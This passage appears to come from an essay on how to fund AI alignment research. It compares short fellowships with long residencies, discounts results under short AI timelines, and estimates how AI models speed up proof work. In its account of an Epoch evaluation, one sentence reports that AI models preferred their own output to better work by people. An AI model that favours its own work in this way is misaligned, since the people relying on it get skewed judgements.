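A good argument for funding many short places is that selection predicts performance poorly, and a few people may account for most of a cohort's value. Suppose that one applicant in 50 is exceptional and that the selectors can't tell which. A group of 73 would include at least one such person 77% of the time, compared with 33% for a group of 20. If mentors can recognise that person after three months, the funder can use the reserve to pay for the rest of their year and get most of the benefit of a long fellowship at a lower price.

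Supporters of longer residencies doubt that mentors can recognise exceptional theorists so soon. Judging by Dovetail and logical induction, a good theorist may have nothing to show after three months. Extensions would then go to people with quick experiments instead of exceptional theorists.

Both arguments are about what a mentor can see at month three, which a funder could test. Mentors would privately rate their fellows at that point, and the funder would extend the fellowships of the best and of a few with low ratings. If the low-rated fellows did about as well as the best by the end of the year, short trials would be a bad way to choose theorists. The test would need several intakes, and some money would go to low-rated fellows when others might have used it better.

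Until somebody runs such a test, long residencies seem the safer choice for work on definitions, and short workshops for work that gives quick feedback, such as proofs or experiments. This is a judgement based on a few cases of conceptual work.

### If results have to come soon

Some people in alignment think that powerful AI will arrive within a few years, and that any format whose results take longer is a waste of money. The delays are long. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a decision on a seminar proposal takes 8 to 10 weeks. With the wait for a slot, one to two years pass before the seminar meets. The wait at Oberwolfach is about two years, and the best papers from AIM workshops appeared three to five years after the meeting.

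The effect of a deadline depends on how certain it is. If *h* is the chance, in any given year, that it becomes too late for a new result to help, then a result that arrives after *t* years keeps (1 − *h*)*ᵗ* of its value.

| When the result arrives | *h* = 25% | *h* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year, such as an experiment from a fellowship | 75% | 95% |
| After 4 years, from a workshop held soon | 32% | 81% |
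| After 6 years, from a workshop with a two-year wait | 18% | 74% |

With a yearly risk of 25%, the six-year result has to be about four times as valuable as the one-year result to have the same expected value. With a risk of 5%, it has to be only 1.3 times as valuable. Somebody who thinks the two risks equally likely should count the six-year result at 46% of its value. That is a heavy discount, but a new definition that many people build on could easily be worth several ordinary experiments, so short timelines rule out slow formats only for a funder who is nearly certain of them.

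A funder can also remove much of the delay without changing the format, because the two-year wait comes from the queue for a popular building. Four people can meet for a week in a rented house next month. Dagstuhl's organisers now delay some repeat seminars until three years after the previous one, partly to give current topics slightly higher priority. MATS is faster than Dagstuhl. Applications for its autumn 2026 programme closed on 7 June, and the programme ended just under six months later, on 4 December.

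Short timelines also weaken the case for funding newcomers. Someone who starts a fellowship this winter may need a year to become useful and several years to lead a project. A theorist freed from teaching by a funder can start work the following week on a problem they already know. A funder who needs results within three years should therefore spend most of the money on experienced people and small teams, and only a little on training.

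### What AI changes

AI models now prove hard theorems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. This should shorten the step from an idea to a proof in conceptual work. How much time it saves depends on how much of a project that step takes up.

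Let *s* be the share of a project that AI doesn't speed up, and let AI do the rest *k* times as fast. The whole project then goes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast. If finding the right definition takes 40% of the time, and proofs and writing go five times as fast, the project goes 1.9 times as fast, and a year's work fits into about six months. If finding the definition takes 80% of the time, the project goes only 1.2 times as fast, and a year's work still takes ten months.

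The evidence on how well models do the first part is less encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses would be a problem when choosing between two definitions.

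Epoch's tasks include planning research projects and graphic design but not mathematics, so they are only a rough guide to conceptual work. The scores are also rising fast. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models averaged 65%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two sets of scores are comparable, a funder shouldn't base a five-year plan on the gap.

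METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that gives an idea of how quickly AI tools improve. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to speed up a script for training a model. Each person had eight hours of working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Both groups had AI, so this is the gain from using a better model. The trial was a small pilot on an engineering task with an exact score, and conceptual work such as writing a definition can't be timed that way. Still, the result suggests that the time experimental work takes is falling quickly, which weakens the case for training many people to do it.

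Faster proofs may also help researchers find definitions. In November 2012, four people spent a week at MIRI finding flaws in one version of a truth rule after another. A model that finds such a flaw in an hour would let the same group try many more versions. Organisers could give the problem list to a model on Monday evening and drop whatever it had solved or refuted by Tuesday morning, though someone would have to check that it had answered the question the group meant.

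AI might also ease the shortage of mentors, because a newcomer can ask a model to explain a proof at any hour. Suppose this cut the mentor's time in the first twelve weeks from five hours a week to three. The six theorists could then support 53 three-month fellows or 16 year-long ones. At success rates of 10% and 30%, the short fellowship would add 5.3 researchers and the long one 4.8, so the short one would add more even if no theorist sold any time. But if models can also do the work that newcomers usually start with, the field needs fewer newcomers, and the short fellowship's 10% success rate should fall.

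On balance, AI makes the problems-first division more attractive than it looks from the numbers alone. When proofs are easy to produce, the scarce skill is knowing what is worth proving, and small groups of experienced people are still the best source of that skill. A funder who agrees could move a few fellowships' worth of money into small-team weeks and release time, and give each team a budget for running models. MATS allows its fellows $8,000 a month for computing in autumn 2026. At that rate, a year of computing for one team would cost $96,000, about as much as six of the team's weeks together. A team that mostly needs proofs checked will use far less, so the organisers should start with a small allowance and raise it on request.
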